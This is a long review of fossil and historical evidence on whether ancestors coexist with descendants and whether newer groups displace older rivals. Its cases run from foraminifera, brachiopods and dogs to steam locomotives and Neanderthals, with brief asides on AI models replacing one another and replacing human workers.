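A gap between two species in the fossil record does not prove that they never coexisted. Bapst, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Ancestor-Descendant Relationships in the Fossil Record (With Statistics)*, point out that budding can look like anagenesis when the ancestor's last fossils are missing, but that missing fossils cannot make anagenesis look like budding. Coarse dating can, because two species from the same layer of rock may have lived at different times.

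### Planktonic foraminifera

Planktonic foraminifera are single-celled organisms that drift in the ocean. Their chalky shells pile up on the deep-sea floor, and they have one of the most complete fossil records of any group. In 2011 Tracy Aze and her colleagues published two family trees for the largest group of planktonic foraminifera, covering the time since the end-Cretaceous extinction. One tree contains 339 *morphospecies*, which specialists define by shell appearance. The other contains 210 lineages, which Aze's team made by joining morphospecies that grade into one another. These lineages should correspond more closely to biological species.

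*Future-proofing the Cenozoic macroperforate planktonic foraminifera phylogeny of Aze & others (2011)* (Fordham, Aze and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in the lineage tree, 159 lineages budded from an ancestor that lived on, and 50 arose in pairs from 25 ancestors that split in two. The ancestor therefore survived in 159 of 184 branching events, or 86 per cent. In the morphospecies tree, every branching was by budding, so the ancestor always survived.

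The same shells yield two different results because specialists define morphospecies by dividing continuous lineages, somewhat artificially, into segments. Two morphospecies can even belong to one lineage at the same time, as *Dentoglobigerina globosa* and *D. altispira* did for about 23 million years. A count of morphospecies would treat them as two coexisting species. An ancestor may also survive only very briefly alongside its descendants. *Globoturborotalita martini* produced two new morphospecies shortly before it disappeared, and the tree records both as budding.

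A different convention gives the opposite result, that no ancestor ever survives. Followers of the German entomologist Willi Hennig hold that a species ends whenever it splits, even if one branch looks exactly like the ancestor. The 86 per cent figure comes from a more useful definition than either extreme, but it covers only branching events. A lineage that changes without branching, a process called anagenesis, remains a single lineage in Aze's tree, so the figure excludes such changes.

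### Snails, trilobites and dinosaurs

In *Punctuated equilibria remains the dominant pattern of morphospecies origin*, Anderson and Allmon (2025) allowed for anagenesis, in which one species changes into another without branching. They took family trees, mostly built for other purposes, of 30 fossil groups containing 497 species, and checked whether each species overlapped in time with its closest relatives. They found that 79 per cent of the species had arisen by branching, or 57 per cent when they ignored overlaps within a single unit of time. They treated every unclear case as anagenesis, so the real share that arose by branching may be higher.

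Their criterion, "persistence of ancestor", also counts overlapping sister species that both differ from their common ancestor, so the 79 per cent includes bifurcation as well as budding. In the foraminifera, budding produced 76 per cent of the new lineages (159 of 209). If that share held in the other groups, which is only a guess, between 43 and 60 per cent of species would have arisen alongside a surviving ancestor.

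That guess may be too low. *"Super-progenitor" species and the distribution of sampled descendants* (Parins-Fukuchi, 2026) cites a 1995 finding by Wagner and Erwin that bifurcation was relatively rare among fossils. In *Comparing cal3 and other a posteriori time-scaling approaches in a case study*, Bapst and Hopkins (2016) fitted a model of branching, extinction and fossil discovery to a family of Cambrian trilobites and found more support for budding than for anagenesis. In a talk the same year, Bapst and his co-authors suggested that the trilobites might have evolved entirely by budding.

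The Bermudan land snail *Poecilozonites* is one exception. It was one of the two original examples used to support the idea that new species branch off from stable ancestors. Better dating has since shown that its ancestral forms did not persist. The snails changed size across whole populations as sea level rose and fell.

*A transitional species of Daspletosaurus Russell, 1970 from the Judith River Formation* argues that a line of tyrannosaurs also changed without branching, and *A new, transitional centrosaurine ceratopsid from the Upper Cretaceous Two Medicine Formation* makes a similar case for some horned dinosaurs. The second paper notes that finding two of the supposed stages in rocks of the same age would refute the idea. Dinosaur fossils are so few that the lack of such a find is only weak evidence for unbranched change.

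Living species provide a separate check. Family trees built from DNA show how often lineages branch, at a rate λ, but not whether the ancestor lived on. Fossils show how often new species appear, at a rate λ*. If β is the chance that a branching is a bifurcation and λₐ is the rate of anagenesis, then Silvestro and colleagues' model gives

λ* = λ(1 − β) + 2λβ + λₐ

because budding adds one new species, bifurcation adds two and anagenesis adds one. Subtracting λ from both sides leaves

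λ* − λ = λβ + λₐ

The right-hand side is the rate at which ancestral species end by evolving into other species. The two measured rates should therefore match only if all new species arise by budding.

In nine groups with both kinds of data, the rates matched in three. In five others, the fossil rate was higher in a way consistent with the model, and the ninth group did not fit. Ancestors therefore seem to have ended fairly often in more than half of the groups, although the fossil rate would also be higher if taxonomists divided lineages finely.

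The survival rate implied by the excess of λ* over λ depends on how much of the excess comes from bifurcation and how much from anagenesis. For example, if λ is 0.10 per million years and λ* is 0.15, ancestors survive in half of the events that produce new species if bifurcation explains the whole difference, and in two-thirds if anagenesis does.

### Early human relatives

Palaeoanthropologists have proposed several ancestor–descendant pairs among the hominins, the group that includes people and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, estimated when each species began and ended. The oldest and youngest known fossils almost never come from a species' first and last members, so they used 385 fossil occurrences to model how much of each species' span was missing. The chance of fossilisation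 varies between periods in one version of the model and over a species' lifetime in the other. The overlaps below are calculated from their central estimates of these dates.

| Supposed ancestor and descendant | Overlap on published fossil dates (million years) | Overlap if preservation varies between periods | Overlap if preservation varies over a species' lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paranthropus aethiopicus* and *P. boisei* | None | 0.92 | 1.31 |
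| *Australopithecus anamensis* and *A. afarensis* | None | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Van Holstein and Foley conclude that, if the proposed ancestor in each pair was the actual ancestor, it survived alongside its descendant for more than half a million years. One of their models gives a shorter overlap for *Australopithecus*.

These overlaps depend heavily on the correction for missing fossils. On average, the models moved the origin of a species back by 0.37 or 0.49 million years and its extinction forward by 0.15 or 0.27 million years. If one species' known fossils end just as another's begin, an average correction alone would make the two overlap by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 million years. The correction is reasonable because hominin fossils are rare, but the result for *Paranthropus* is inferred from a model and is not a record of the two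 species found together. The evidence for overlap between *A. anamensis* and *A. afarensis* is somewhat better, because van Holstein and Foley also cite separate evidence that the two were contemporaries.

### How long species last

Half a million years is also about the overlap we would expect if the two species had no effect on each other. Mammal species last about one million years on average. If every species runs the same constant risk of extinction, whatever its age, a new species and its ancestor can each expect to last another million years after they split. The ancestor would then outlast the descendant half the time, and the average overlap would be half a million years. A long overlap is therefore not evidence that two species had found a stable way of living together.

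The same assumption implies that few ancestral species survive for long. The share still alive after a time t is e^(−t/L), where L is the average lifespan of a species. For mammals, that is 5 per cent after three million years and about one in 22,000 after ten million. The extinction rates that Parins-Fukuchi estimated for foraminifera, sea urchins and sea lilies imply longer average lifespans, of roughly 9 to 25 million years. Even with an average of 25 million years, fewer than 2 per cent of species would survive for 100 million years.

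Clades last much longer than their species because new species replace those that go extinct. A clade of twenty mammal species with average lifespans would lose about twenty species every million years, but it could continue indefinitely if about as many new ones appeared. A way of life, such as grazing or filtering food from seawater, can persist this way through a long series of species, nearly all of them now extinct.

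### Bacteria beside animals

Bacteria are probably the most striking example of old life persisting beside new. They are far older than animals, vastly outnumber them and show no sign of being replaced. But bacteria are an enormous clade, and the fate of individual species within it is much harder to trace. Ancient bacterial fossils rarely preserve enough detail to tell species apart, so nobody knows how long a bacterial species typically lasts. Living bacteria have also been evolving for as long as animals have. *Escherichia coli*, for instance, is a newcomer that lives mainly in the guts of warm-blooded animals, which did not exist for most of bacterial history.

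Bacterial ways of life are old, and they persist largely because animals never took them over. No animal can turn nitrogen gas into a usable nutrient, or live deep in rock on hydrogen and minerals without oxygen. The niches of animals and bacteria overlap very little, so animals' greater size and intelligence give them no advantage that matters. The survival of bacteria is less reassuring for people, because developers are building AI specifically to do human work.

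Bacteria have also displaced one another. More than two billion years ago, oxygen from cyanobacteria began to build up in the air and surface waters. Many older microbes could not tolerate it and disappeared from most of the planet's surface. Their descendants are still abundant, but they live in places without oxygen, such as mud, deep rock and animal guts.

### Sharing a time without sharing a place

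Coexistence requires two lineages to persist in the same region, but many new species begin in a different region from their ancestors. In *Detecting the geographical pattern of speciation from species-level phylogenies*, Barraclough and Vogler (2000) compared the ranges of close relatives in several groups of animals and found that species had mostly formed in geographically isolated populations. An ancestor and descendant on different islands could both survive for a million years without competing.

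When an ancestral species and its descendant meet, the ancestor usually starts with a larger population and a wider range. Caetano and Quental, in *How important is budding speciation for comparative studies?*, expect that where the two compete, daughter species last long enough to leave fossils only if they have become different enough to escape exclusion. Others die out early or merge back into the ancestor by interbreeding, so few of them are counted. The high survival rate of ancestors therefore comes partly from cases where the ancestor was the stronger competitor, which makes it a poor guide to what happens when the newcomer has a large advantage.

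A daughter species that wiped out its ancestor within a few thousand years would be hard to recognise in the fossil record. The ancestor would seem to have evolved into the daughter species without branching, and palaeontologists would probably call the change anagenesis. Some of the cases without overlap in Anderson and Allmon's survey could be such displacements.

Slow displacement should be easier to detect, because ancestors would tend to die out before their descendants. *Speciation and extinction asymmetries in paleontological phylogenies* tested this on five family trees of foraminifera, fossil algae and graptoloids, an extinct group of colonial plankton. If age made no difference, the ancestor would die out first about half the time, and ancestor and descendant would be equally likely to produce the next new species. All five trees were strongly nonrandom. The general pattern was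 a "step-series", in which the ancestor tends to disappear first and the descendant tends to produce the next species.

This pattern would appear if descendants were slowly outcompeting their ancestors, but it would also appear if lineages were simply cut into morphospecies. When a population changes gradually and specialists divide it into overlapping forms, the earlier form disappears first and the later one gives rise to the next. Repeating the test on a tree of whole lineages, like the one Aze's team built, would help separate the two explanations.

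## Whether new groups displaced older rivals in the fossil record

Marsupial and placental mammals, Moravec's main example, have evolved separately for well over 100 million years, unlike an ancestor and its descendant. Where they compete, they do so largely because they have come to live in similar ways. The fossil record contains many such pairs of distantly related groups in which one declined as the other spread, and palaeontologists long attributed these declines to competition.

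Researchers have since re-examined several famous pairs of rivals with far more fossils and with methods that allow for gaps in the record. They found that newer rivals probably harmed some dogs and conifers, but they found little support for the textbook case of displacement.

### What different causes would leave behind

A group's diversity, usually measured as its number of genera or species, depends on how often new ones originate and how often existing ones die out. Competition could reduce diversity by slowing origination or by speeding up extinction. A group will dwindle if it stops producing new species, even if its existing species last as long as before.

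Competition is also only one of the reasons why a newer group might take over, and each predicts a different history.

| Cause | Older group | Newer group |
|---|---|---|
| Competition from the newer group | Declines gradually, as extinctions rise or originations fall | Spreads while the older group is still common |
| A mass extinction | Collapses suddenly, along with many unrelated groups | Spreads only after the collapse |
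| Residents' advantage | Holds its ground until something else removes it | Stays marginal until then, and may afterwards keep the older group from returning |

Palaeontologists call the gradual replacement of one group by another a *double wedge*, because on a chart that shows diversity as width, one group narrows as the other widens. Residents' advantage, or *niche incumbency*, resembles the priority effect in the competition equations. Fraser, Soul and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Biotic Interactions in Deep Time*, define it as residents preventing new species with similar niches from colonising habitats that would otherwise suit them. Mammals, the usual example, lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years. Nearly all of these mammals were small, and large mammalian grazers and predators evolved only after the end-Cretaceous extinction had removed the resident dinosaurs.

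Incumbency can protect an older group from a rival that would beat it on equal terms, but only while the older group remains established. After a disaster, whichever group recovers first becomes the incumbent, so the advantage can pass to the rival.

A double wedge is weak evidence of competition on its own. Suppose two groups start with 100 genera each and never meet. One stays at 100, while the other grows by a net 1 per cent per million years. After 250 million years the growing group has about 1,200 genera, and the other group's share has fallen from half to less than 8 per cent, although it has lost no diversity. Two groups can also respond in opposite ways to the same change in climate, or live in different habitats and rarely meet.

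*Beyond Competition* (Lidgard, 2002) reviewed 30 large-scale displacements that palaeontologists had proposed over the previous half-century. Most of the original studies assumed without justification that the supposed rivals lived in the same way. Most also counted families across whole geological intervals, so they could not show whether the rivals had occurred together in the same communities. Few recorded changes in abundance or geographical range, which could have provided strong independent evidence for competition or for some other cause.

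### Brachiopods and bivalves

Brachiopods are two-shelled animals that live on the sea floor and filter food from the water. Many bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels, live the same way, although the two groups are not closely related. Brachiopods were very diverse in the Palaeozoic era, but bivalves are far more diverse today. This changed around the Permian–Triassic mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, which killed roughly nine in ten marine species. Textbooks long taught that bivalves were better adapted and outcompeted brachiopods.

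In *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023) tested this with about 153,000 fossil records of brachiopods and 179,000 of bivalves, covering nearly 6,000 genera. For the Permian to the Jurassic, the period around the switch, they also checked the name and dates of every genus and added some 6,000 records from China. They estimated origination and extinction rates with a model that allowed for missing fossils.

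If bivalves had been displacing brachiopods, brachiopod extinctions should have risen, or originations fallen, as bivalves diversified. Instead, the two groups' extinction and origination rates followed broadly similar courses until the Jurassic. In the end-Permian mass extinction, the extinction rate of brachiopods was almost double that of bivalves. Several brachiopod orders vanished, while the main groups of bivalves survived. The brachiopod orders that survived the extinction or arose after it show no long-term decline. By the Middle to Late Jurassic they were as diverse as they had been in the Permian, even though they had shared the sea floor with bivalves the whole time.

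This recovery is also evidence against incumbency, because bivalves began to recover immediately but did not stop brachiopods from starting to recover about 2 million years later. Heat better explains the delay. The seas were exceptionally hot after the extinction, and high temperatures were associated with fewer new brachiopod genera but not fewer new bivalve genera.

Fewer new brachiopod genera appeared when bivalves were diverse, but this is weak evidence of competition. Fewer new bivalve genera appeared at those times too. Both groups produced many new genera after mass extinctions, when diversity was low, and this shared rebound is enough to create the correlation. Guo and colleagues did not find this correlation in periods without a mass extinction. It was strong for burrowing bivalves, even though bivalves living on the surface share more of the brachiopods' food and space and would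 be expected to compete with them more.

Other researchers interpret the record differently. In 2015 Lee Hsiang Liow and her colleagues found that more new brachiopods appeared when bivalve extinctions increased, as would happen if the losses had freed brachiopods from competition. Fraser and colleagues cite this as evidence that interactions between the groups mattered more than climate. Guo and colleagues reply that, in the same analysis, brachiopod extinctions also "caused" brachiopod originations, so disasters that struck both groups could explain both links. This makes the evidence for competition ambiguous but does not rule it out. In cage experiments, mussels have increased the death rate of brachiopods, especially when predators were absent. In the wild, predators and other disturbances seem to usually prevent one competitor from eliminating the other.

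If Guo and colleagues are right, bivalves gained their lead mainly by surviving a catastrophe better, then widened it by diversifying quickly from the Cretaceous onwards. A successor can therefore become dominant without taking anything from its predecessor if it withstands shocks that the predecessor does not.

### Bryozoans

Many bryozoans, which are tiny colonial animals, grow as crusts over rocks and shells. When two colonies meet, one often grows over the other, and fossils sometimes preserve the result. Cheilostomes routinely overgrow cyclostomes, the group that dominated before them. This leaves little doubt that the two groups compete and that cheilostomes usually win. Evidence this clear is rare in the fossil record.

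In *When fossil clades ‘compete’*, Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021) compiled 40,190 fossil records from the past 150 million years. Cheilostomes became the majority of bryozoan species in the average local community about 85 to 75 million years ago. They overtook cyclostomes in number of genera worldwide about 77 to 69 million years ago. We would expect this order if cheilostomes had outcompeted cyclostomes in one local community after another until they led worldwide.

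To test whether they had, Lidgard and colleagues asked whether past values of one series help to predict later values of another. Statisticians call this *Granger causality*, and it is a weaker claim than saying that one thing physically brings about another. If X₁ and X₂ are two series, such as the extinction rates of cheilostomes and cyclostomes on a logarithmic scale, the model is

dX₂ = −α(X₂ − μ₂ − β(X₁ − μ₁)) dt + σ dB

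μ₁ and μ₂ are the long-run averages of the two series, α is how strongly X₂ returns towards its average, and the last term adds random fluctuations of size σ. X₁ has no influence on X₂ if β is zero, but if β is positive, a period of high X₁ tends to raise X₂ afterwards.

If cheilostomes displaced cyclostomes, a rise in cheilostome originations should have slowed cyclostome originations or increased cyclostome extinctions. In both comparisons, the model with no link had the most support. The clearest link was between the two groups' extinction rates, where the data favoured influence in both directions over no influence by a factor of 3.9. If anything, the two rates rose together, but the plausible range for β, the strength of the influence, included zero in each direction. Changes in the make-up of local communities had no detectable connection with either group's worldwide rates.

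Cyclostomes have persisted with no sustained decline in genera, while cheilostomes have continued to diversify. Lidgard and colleagues suggest that some cyclostomes may reproduce or settle in ways that avoid encounters they would lose. The researchers had too little data on overgrowth to test its effect directly, so their analysis could have missed a real influence. But the survival of cyclostomes shows that a group can lose most direct contests for tens of millions of years without disappearing. Jablonski (2017) argues in *Approaches to Macroevolution* that the way individual organisms affect one another is a poor guide to how their clades affect one another's diversity.

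### Dogs and their rivals

The case for displacement is stronger among the dogs of North America. Two of the dog family's three subfamilies, the Hesperocyoninae and Borophaginae, are extinct. The third, the Caninae, includes all living wolves, foxes and other dogs.

In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids* (2015), Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues compared the rise and fall of each dog subfamily with changes in climate, body size and the diversity of other carnivores. Competition from distantly related carnivores that lived in similar ways explained more of the rise and fall than climate or the evolution of body size did. Both extinct subfamilies declined because species died out and new ones failed to replace them. Cats, which had come from Asia, were important rivals. HeritageDaily's *Competition from the ancestors of cats drove the extinction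 of many species* (2015) reports that the analysis used more than 2,000 fossils and that the cats' arrival contributed to the loss of as many as 40 dog species.

The subfamily Caninae apparently did not suffer from competition with cats. Its species also died out, but new ones replaced them. According to Agência FAPESP, the researchers assume that the Caninae survived because they differed ecologically from cats and from the other dogs. This fits Chesson's condition, under which a weaker competitor can survive if its niche overlaps little enough with the stronger one's.

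The advantage of already being established may have shaped the same history. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* suggests that earlier carnivores kept dogs from evolving into large, specialised meat-eaters. By about 16 million years ago, the cat-like nimravids had died out and the bear-dogs, a separate family, were in decline. Dogs were then largely alone in this role until cats arrived about 10 million years ago. But the paper also notes that overlapping diversity curves cannot establish competition without evidence that the animals used similar resources. That evidence is harder to get for other carnivores, because specialists know their species and family trees less well than those of dogs.

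Graciotti, Quental and Gonçalves Neto (2025) tried to measure competition within the dog family more directly in *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*, accounting for whether species shared places and body forms as well as periods of time. Competition slowed the appearance of new species while the family was first expanding, but had no such effect later and did not increase extinctions. They did not test the effect of cats, but their results show how competition could limit a group without killing off its existing species.

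### Conifers and flowering plants

Conifers were among the dominant plants on land in the Triassic and Jurassic. Flowering plants spread rapidly from the middle of the Cretaceous and now make up about 90 per cent of land plant species, while only about 600 species of conifer remain. An account in TheScienceBreaker lists possible advantages of flowering plants, including faster growth, pollination by insects and new chemical defences.

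Condamine, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *The rise of angiosperms pushed conifers to decline during global cooling*, combined conifer fossils with family trees of living conifers. They found that conifer extinctions increased between 110 and 100 million years ago and have stayed high since. The rise of flowering plants (angiosperms) explained this better than climate or the passage of time. They concluded that competition had pushed conifers out of the warm tropics.

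The statistical support for this conclusion is uneven. In the fossils, conifer extinctions increased with the diversity of flowering plants, but they also increased as the climate cooled. Flowering plants diversified and the climate cooled during much of the same period, so their effects are difficult to separate.

Condamine and colleagues compared models fitted to the family trees using AICc, a score that is lower for models that fit closely with few parameters; lower is better. On the more recent of their two trees, the best model had conifer extinctions increasing with the share of flowering plants. It scored 3.0 points better than the best model in which extinction changed only with time, and 3.4 better than a model in which nothing changed. A 3-point gap means the data support the leading model about 4.5 times as strongly, a modest preference. A model in which flowering plants instead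 slowed the origin of new conifers scored only 0.4 points worse than the best model, so this tree doesn't show how flowering plants would have harmed conifers.

Birks (2020), in the commentary *Angiosperms versus gymnosperms in the Cretaceous*, praised the study's approach but noted that evidence of one plant clade displacing another is very rare. Ma, Condamine and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Global Land Plant Diversification Dynamics Across the Phanerozoic*, analysed almost 40,000 fossil records from all the major groups of land plants, along with twelve possible influences on their diversity. They found only one pattern consistent with displacement. Between 300 and 100 million years ago, fewer new genera of ferns and their allies appeared as gymnosperms (seed plants without flowers, including conifers and cycads) diversified.

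Ma and colleagues used gymnosperms and flowering plants to illustrate what displacement should look like, but they report no such association between the two. This weakens the 2020 case that flowering plants displaced conifers. It does not directly contradict that result, because conifers are only one part of the gymnosperms and the newer model included more possible explanations.

The finding about ferns has the same weakness as the apparent competition between bivalves and brachiopods. When gymnosperms were diverse, fewer new gymnosperms appeared too, so something that affected both ferns and gymnosperms could explain the pattern. The model also linked the rates of three plant groups to selenium in marine sediments. Ma and colleagues interpret the selenium as a sign of wider changes on Earth, not a direct influence on plants, and describe all their results as correlations.

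Ferns also show how a successor can create opportunities for an older group. Forests of flowering plants provided deep shade and branches to grow on, and several fern lineages diversified faster as these forests spread. Birks cites an analysis of the past 400 million years in which flowering plant diversity had a negligible effect on the diversity of ferns and their allies.

Conifers survive mainly where flowering plants have less of an advantage. Birks notes that conifers often grow in the far north, high in the mountains or on poor, shallow soils. *Insights on the persistence of pines (Pinus species) in the Late Cretaceous* reports that the cycad-like Bennettitales and one family of conifers died out, but that modern conifers fared much better than other gymnosperms.

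Any displacement was also slow. *The stepwise rise of angiosperm‐dominated terrestrial ecosystems* describes a forest in Colombia from the last few million years of the Cretaceous. Flowering plants were the most varied plants there, but relatives of the monkey puzzle tree still dominated the canopy, more than 30 million years after conifer extinctions began to rise.

### When North and South American mammals met

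South America was mostly isolated from other continents for more than 50 million years. Its predators included the sparassodonts, extinct relatives of marsupials, some of which resembled foxes and others sabre-toothed cats. About 3 million years ago, the Isthmus of Panama joined the continent to North America, and animals crossed in both directions.

The Great American Biotic Interchange had a very uneven outcome. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, more than half of the living mammal genera in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 per cent of those in North America have southern ancestry. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues traced the imbalance to heavier extinction among mammals of South American origin, in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange* (2020). That heavier extinction does not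 by itself mean that northern competitors were responsible.

Moravec blamed northern mammals for the loss of the southern marsupials, but the dates are a problem for this explanation. The first northern carnivores to arrive were relatives of raccoons, about 7.3 million years ago, well before the land bridge was complete. These animals ate a mixed diet, so they were unlikely rivals for a specialised predator. *Comparative genomics uncovers the evolutionary history, demography, and molecular adaptations* estimates from DNA that dogs reached South America between 3.9 and 3.5 million years ago. The last known sparassodonts lived about 3 million years ago, and the large sabre-toothed cats appear in South American rocks only after that.

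Dogs may have met the last sparassodonts, but the sabre-toothed cats probably arrived too late to compete with their marsupial-like counterparts. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* (2024) supports this view. It also reports that sparassodont extinctions increased between 9 and 3 million years ago, when the first northern carnivores were arriving, so early immigrants may have played some part.

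The climate was changing at the same time, which makes the immigrants' effect harder to isolate. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (2025) discusses climate change as a trigger for animals moving between the continents. If climate change both let northern animals in and harmed southern ones, the arrivals and the losses would coincide even without competition. Some specialists still think the immigrants did a good deal of damage. According to the DNA study of South American dogs, northern carnivores led to the extinction of many native species.

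Northern mammals came to dominate much of South America, as Moravec said, but his explanation is doubtful for the marsupial relatives that best fit it. About a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in South and Central America, and one has spread through much of the United States.

### Steam locomotives

In each of these cases, missing fossils and changes in the environment leave room for doubt. Strotz and Lieberman (2023), in *The end of the line*, therefore studied an extinction that they could attribute to competition with confidence, that of the steam locomotive. They first set out four criteria for identifying competition as the main cause of an extinction:

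1. Researchers can measure the traits that mattered for the survival of the group's members.
2. The group had direct competitors that overlapped with it in place, time and resources.
3. The group's record runs from beginning to end and includes the vast majority of its members, and researchers know when the competitors first appeared.
4. No cause other than competition applies.

They think finding fossils that meet all four criteria would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Steam locomotives meet them much better. Engineers describe a locomotive by its *tractive effort*, the force with which it can pull a train, and this one number captures almost everything a locomotive is for. Electric and diesel locomotives ran on the same tracks and carried the same passengers and freight, and cars and lorries also took traffic from the railways. The alternative explanations fail because people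 still know how to build steam locomotives, demand for transport did not disappear, and coal remained plentiful at a steady price in real terms.

Strotz and Lieberman used a database of almost every steam locomotive type ever built, about 16,000 designs. For each year, they calculated the mean, highest, lowest and most common tractive effort. The series begins in 1829 with *Stephenson's Rocket*, the first locomotive with all the standard parts of later ones, and ends in 1964, the last year builders introduced several new types. They then used a statistical procedure to identify the years when the trends changed, without using the dates when competitors appeared.

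The mean drifted without a consistent direction until 1881, the year an electric tramway opened at Gross-Lichterfelde, near Berlin. From 1882 to 1945, the mean rose steadily. Strotz and Lieberman explain that electric trains were taking over suburban routes, which needed little power, while steam moved towards heavy freight and fast trains between cities.

This solution had physical limits because the most powerful locomotives overstrained the couplings between carriages and the largest had trouble fitting through tunnels. Meanwhile, the weakest types lost their place too. In 1921, as new roads made car travel between cities practical, rail passenger numbers fell sharply and the trend in the lowest tractive effort changed. Diesel locomotives had been sold since 1925, but wartime controls and petroleum shortages delayed their spread until 1945. After that, the mean tractive effort of steam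 locomotives fell, and their production soon almost stopped.

Economic depressions and wars had only brief effects. During the Second World War, high demand and scarce petroleum increased the production of steam locomotives, but production fell again after the war. A disruption that temporarily favours the older competitor may therefore only delay its loss.

Strotz and Lieberman used this history to build a model of how competition leads to extinction. A group is in a "safe zone" before direct competitors appear. It enters a "danger zone" when competitors take some of its resources and push it towards other uses. It can still survive if competition remains limited, it finds a new way of life, or some of its members work where the competitors do not reach. It enters the "extinction zone" when competitors put pressure on every part of its range.

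They conclude that one clade may replace another only when their niches overlap almost completely and the older one cannot adopt a new way of life. Steam met both conditions. At least one condition seems not to have held for each of the groups that survived (brachiopods, cyclostomes, Caninae and conifers), although the evidence about their niches is much less precise.

The match between 1881 and the first electric competitor is less convincing than the later history. One short tramway could hardly have changed locomotive design across Europe and North America within a year. Railways were also adopting steel rails and better brakes in this period, which allowed heavier trains and created a demand for stronger engines. Strotz and Lieberman give growing demand for fast intercity services, which was not a competitor, as part of the explanation. Matching dates can mislead with locomotives as they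 can with fossils, but the evidence that diesel eventually replaced steam does not depend on this match.

### How far a technology can stand for a clade

Strotz and Lieberman present steam locomotives only as an analogy for a clade. Locomotives do not share a single common ancestor and cannot split into species. They are not strictly extinct, because a few still run as museum pieces and tourist attractions. Competition for resources is also probably more diffuse in living systems, with many species each taking a little.

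To check whether the pattern occurs in nature, Strotz and Lieberman examined body sizes in the Borophaginae, an extinct subfamily of dogs. Sizes began to shift when the first direct competitor appeared, and shifted further as more competitors arrived and niche overlap increased. This fits the pattern, but it is only one comparison, and they chose the group because earlier researchers had already attributed its decline to competition. They say their results cannot yet settle how often competition drives clades extinct.

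Two other differences make technologies easier to displace than species. Steam locomotives existed only because railways ordered them, so a few companies could end production across a continent by changing what they bought, whereas animals keep breeding wherever they can find food and mates. The makers of a technology can also help build its replacement. The American Locomotive Company, a leading builder of steam engines, helped make the diesel locomotive that Strotz and Lieberman count as the first commercial one.

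Locomotives are therefore a better guide to how one family of AI models might replace another, since developers and customers choose between models in much the same way. The comparison also partly fits human workers, because an employer may compare a person and a machine for the same job. But locomotives are kept only for their work, while people who lose their jobs to machines can avoid extinction if they still have food, shelter and some means of paying for them.

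## Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) were the successors in one well-studied case. Neanderthals had been the only humans in Europe for some 350,000 years when modern humans began to spread there from Africa, and several thousand years later the Neanderthals were gone. The two were close relatives that hunted many of the same animals and could have children together. Researchers have bones, tools and DNA from both, but still disagree about whether modern humans outcompeted the Neanderthals, absorbed them or outlasted a population that was already in trouble.

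### When the two populations met

Most of the dates come from radiocarbon, a form of carbon that decays by half every 5,730 years. A bone that is 40,000 years old has less than 1 per cent of its radiocarbon left. If modern carbon makes up 1 per cent of the sample, the bone will appear about 33,000 years old. Contamination therefore tends to make Neanderthals seem to have survived later, and lived alongside modern humans for longer, than they did.

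The disputed cases are mostly in southern Iberia, where some researchers have dated Neanderthal sites to around 30,000 years ago. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, cite newer work that attributes the later dates to contamination and puts the youngest of these sites at 41,000 to 42,000 years old. A 2020 review, *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, still puts the Neanderthals' disappearance from southern Iberia at about 36,000 years ago. In 2014, Thomas Higham and colleagues redated about 40 sites across Europe using better methods of removing contamination, and found that Neanderthal toolmaking had ended by some time between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago.

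Modern humans arrived more than once, and the early groups did not last. A child's tooth from Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in southern France, suggests modern humans were there about 54,000 years ago, but Neanderthals later lived in the shelter again. Modern humans had also reached the Levant by about 120,000 years ago. Shultz and colleagues note these early groups may have died out or merged into the local Neanderthal population. Neanderthals therefore seem to have survived at least one arrival of modern humans before they disappeared.

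By about 45,000 years ago, modern humans were living as far north as Ranis, in Germany. Higham's team estimated that they overlapped with Neanderthals in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. For France and northern Spain, Igor Djakovic and colleagues estimated an overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years in 2022, or roughly 50 to 110 generations. A single date can be off by centuries, so two groups whose dates overlap may never have met. Even a long overlap would not count as coexistence in the ecological sense, because the Neanderthals did not recover once they had become rare.

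### Interbreeding and absorption

People whose ancestors lived mainly outside Africa usually have about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. In 2024 two teams used ancient genomes to date the interbreeding that left it. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues estimated that it lasted from roughly 50,500 to 43,500 years ago. Arev Sümer and colleagues, using bones from Ranis and a Czech cave, dated it to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. Some mixing also happened later, in Europe. A man who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back, but his people contributed little or nothing to later Europeans.

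The Neanderthals may have disappeared by merging into the population of incoming modern humans. In such a merger, part of the older lineage survives, but not as a population with its own way of life. Absorption therefore differs from both coexistence and ordinary displacement.

Small, repeated migrations of modern humans could have absorbed the Neanderthals without an invasion. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, published in 2025, treats modern humans as an effectively infinite population from which migrants repeatedly enter Neanderthal communities of a few thousand people. If newcomers make up a fraction m of the breeding population in each generation, the share of the original ancestry left after n generations is (1 − m)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per generation, about 13 per cent of the Neanderthal ancestry would remain after 200 generations, or about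 5,400 years, and at 2 per cent per generation, less than 2 per cent would remain.

Michael Barton described an older model in ASU Now's *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change*. In that model, the Neanderthals' success in adapting to severe conditions made them vulnerable to being absorbed by more numerous modern humans.

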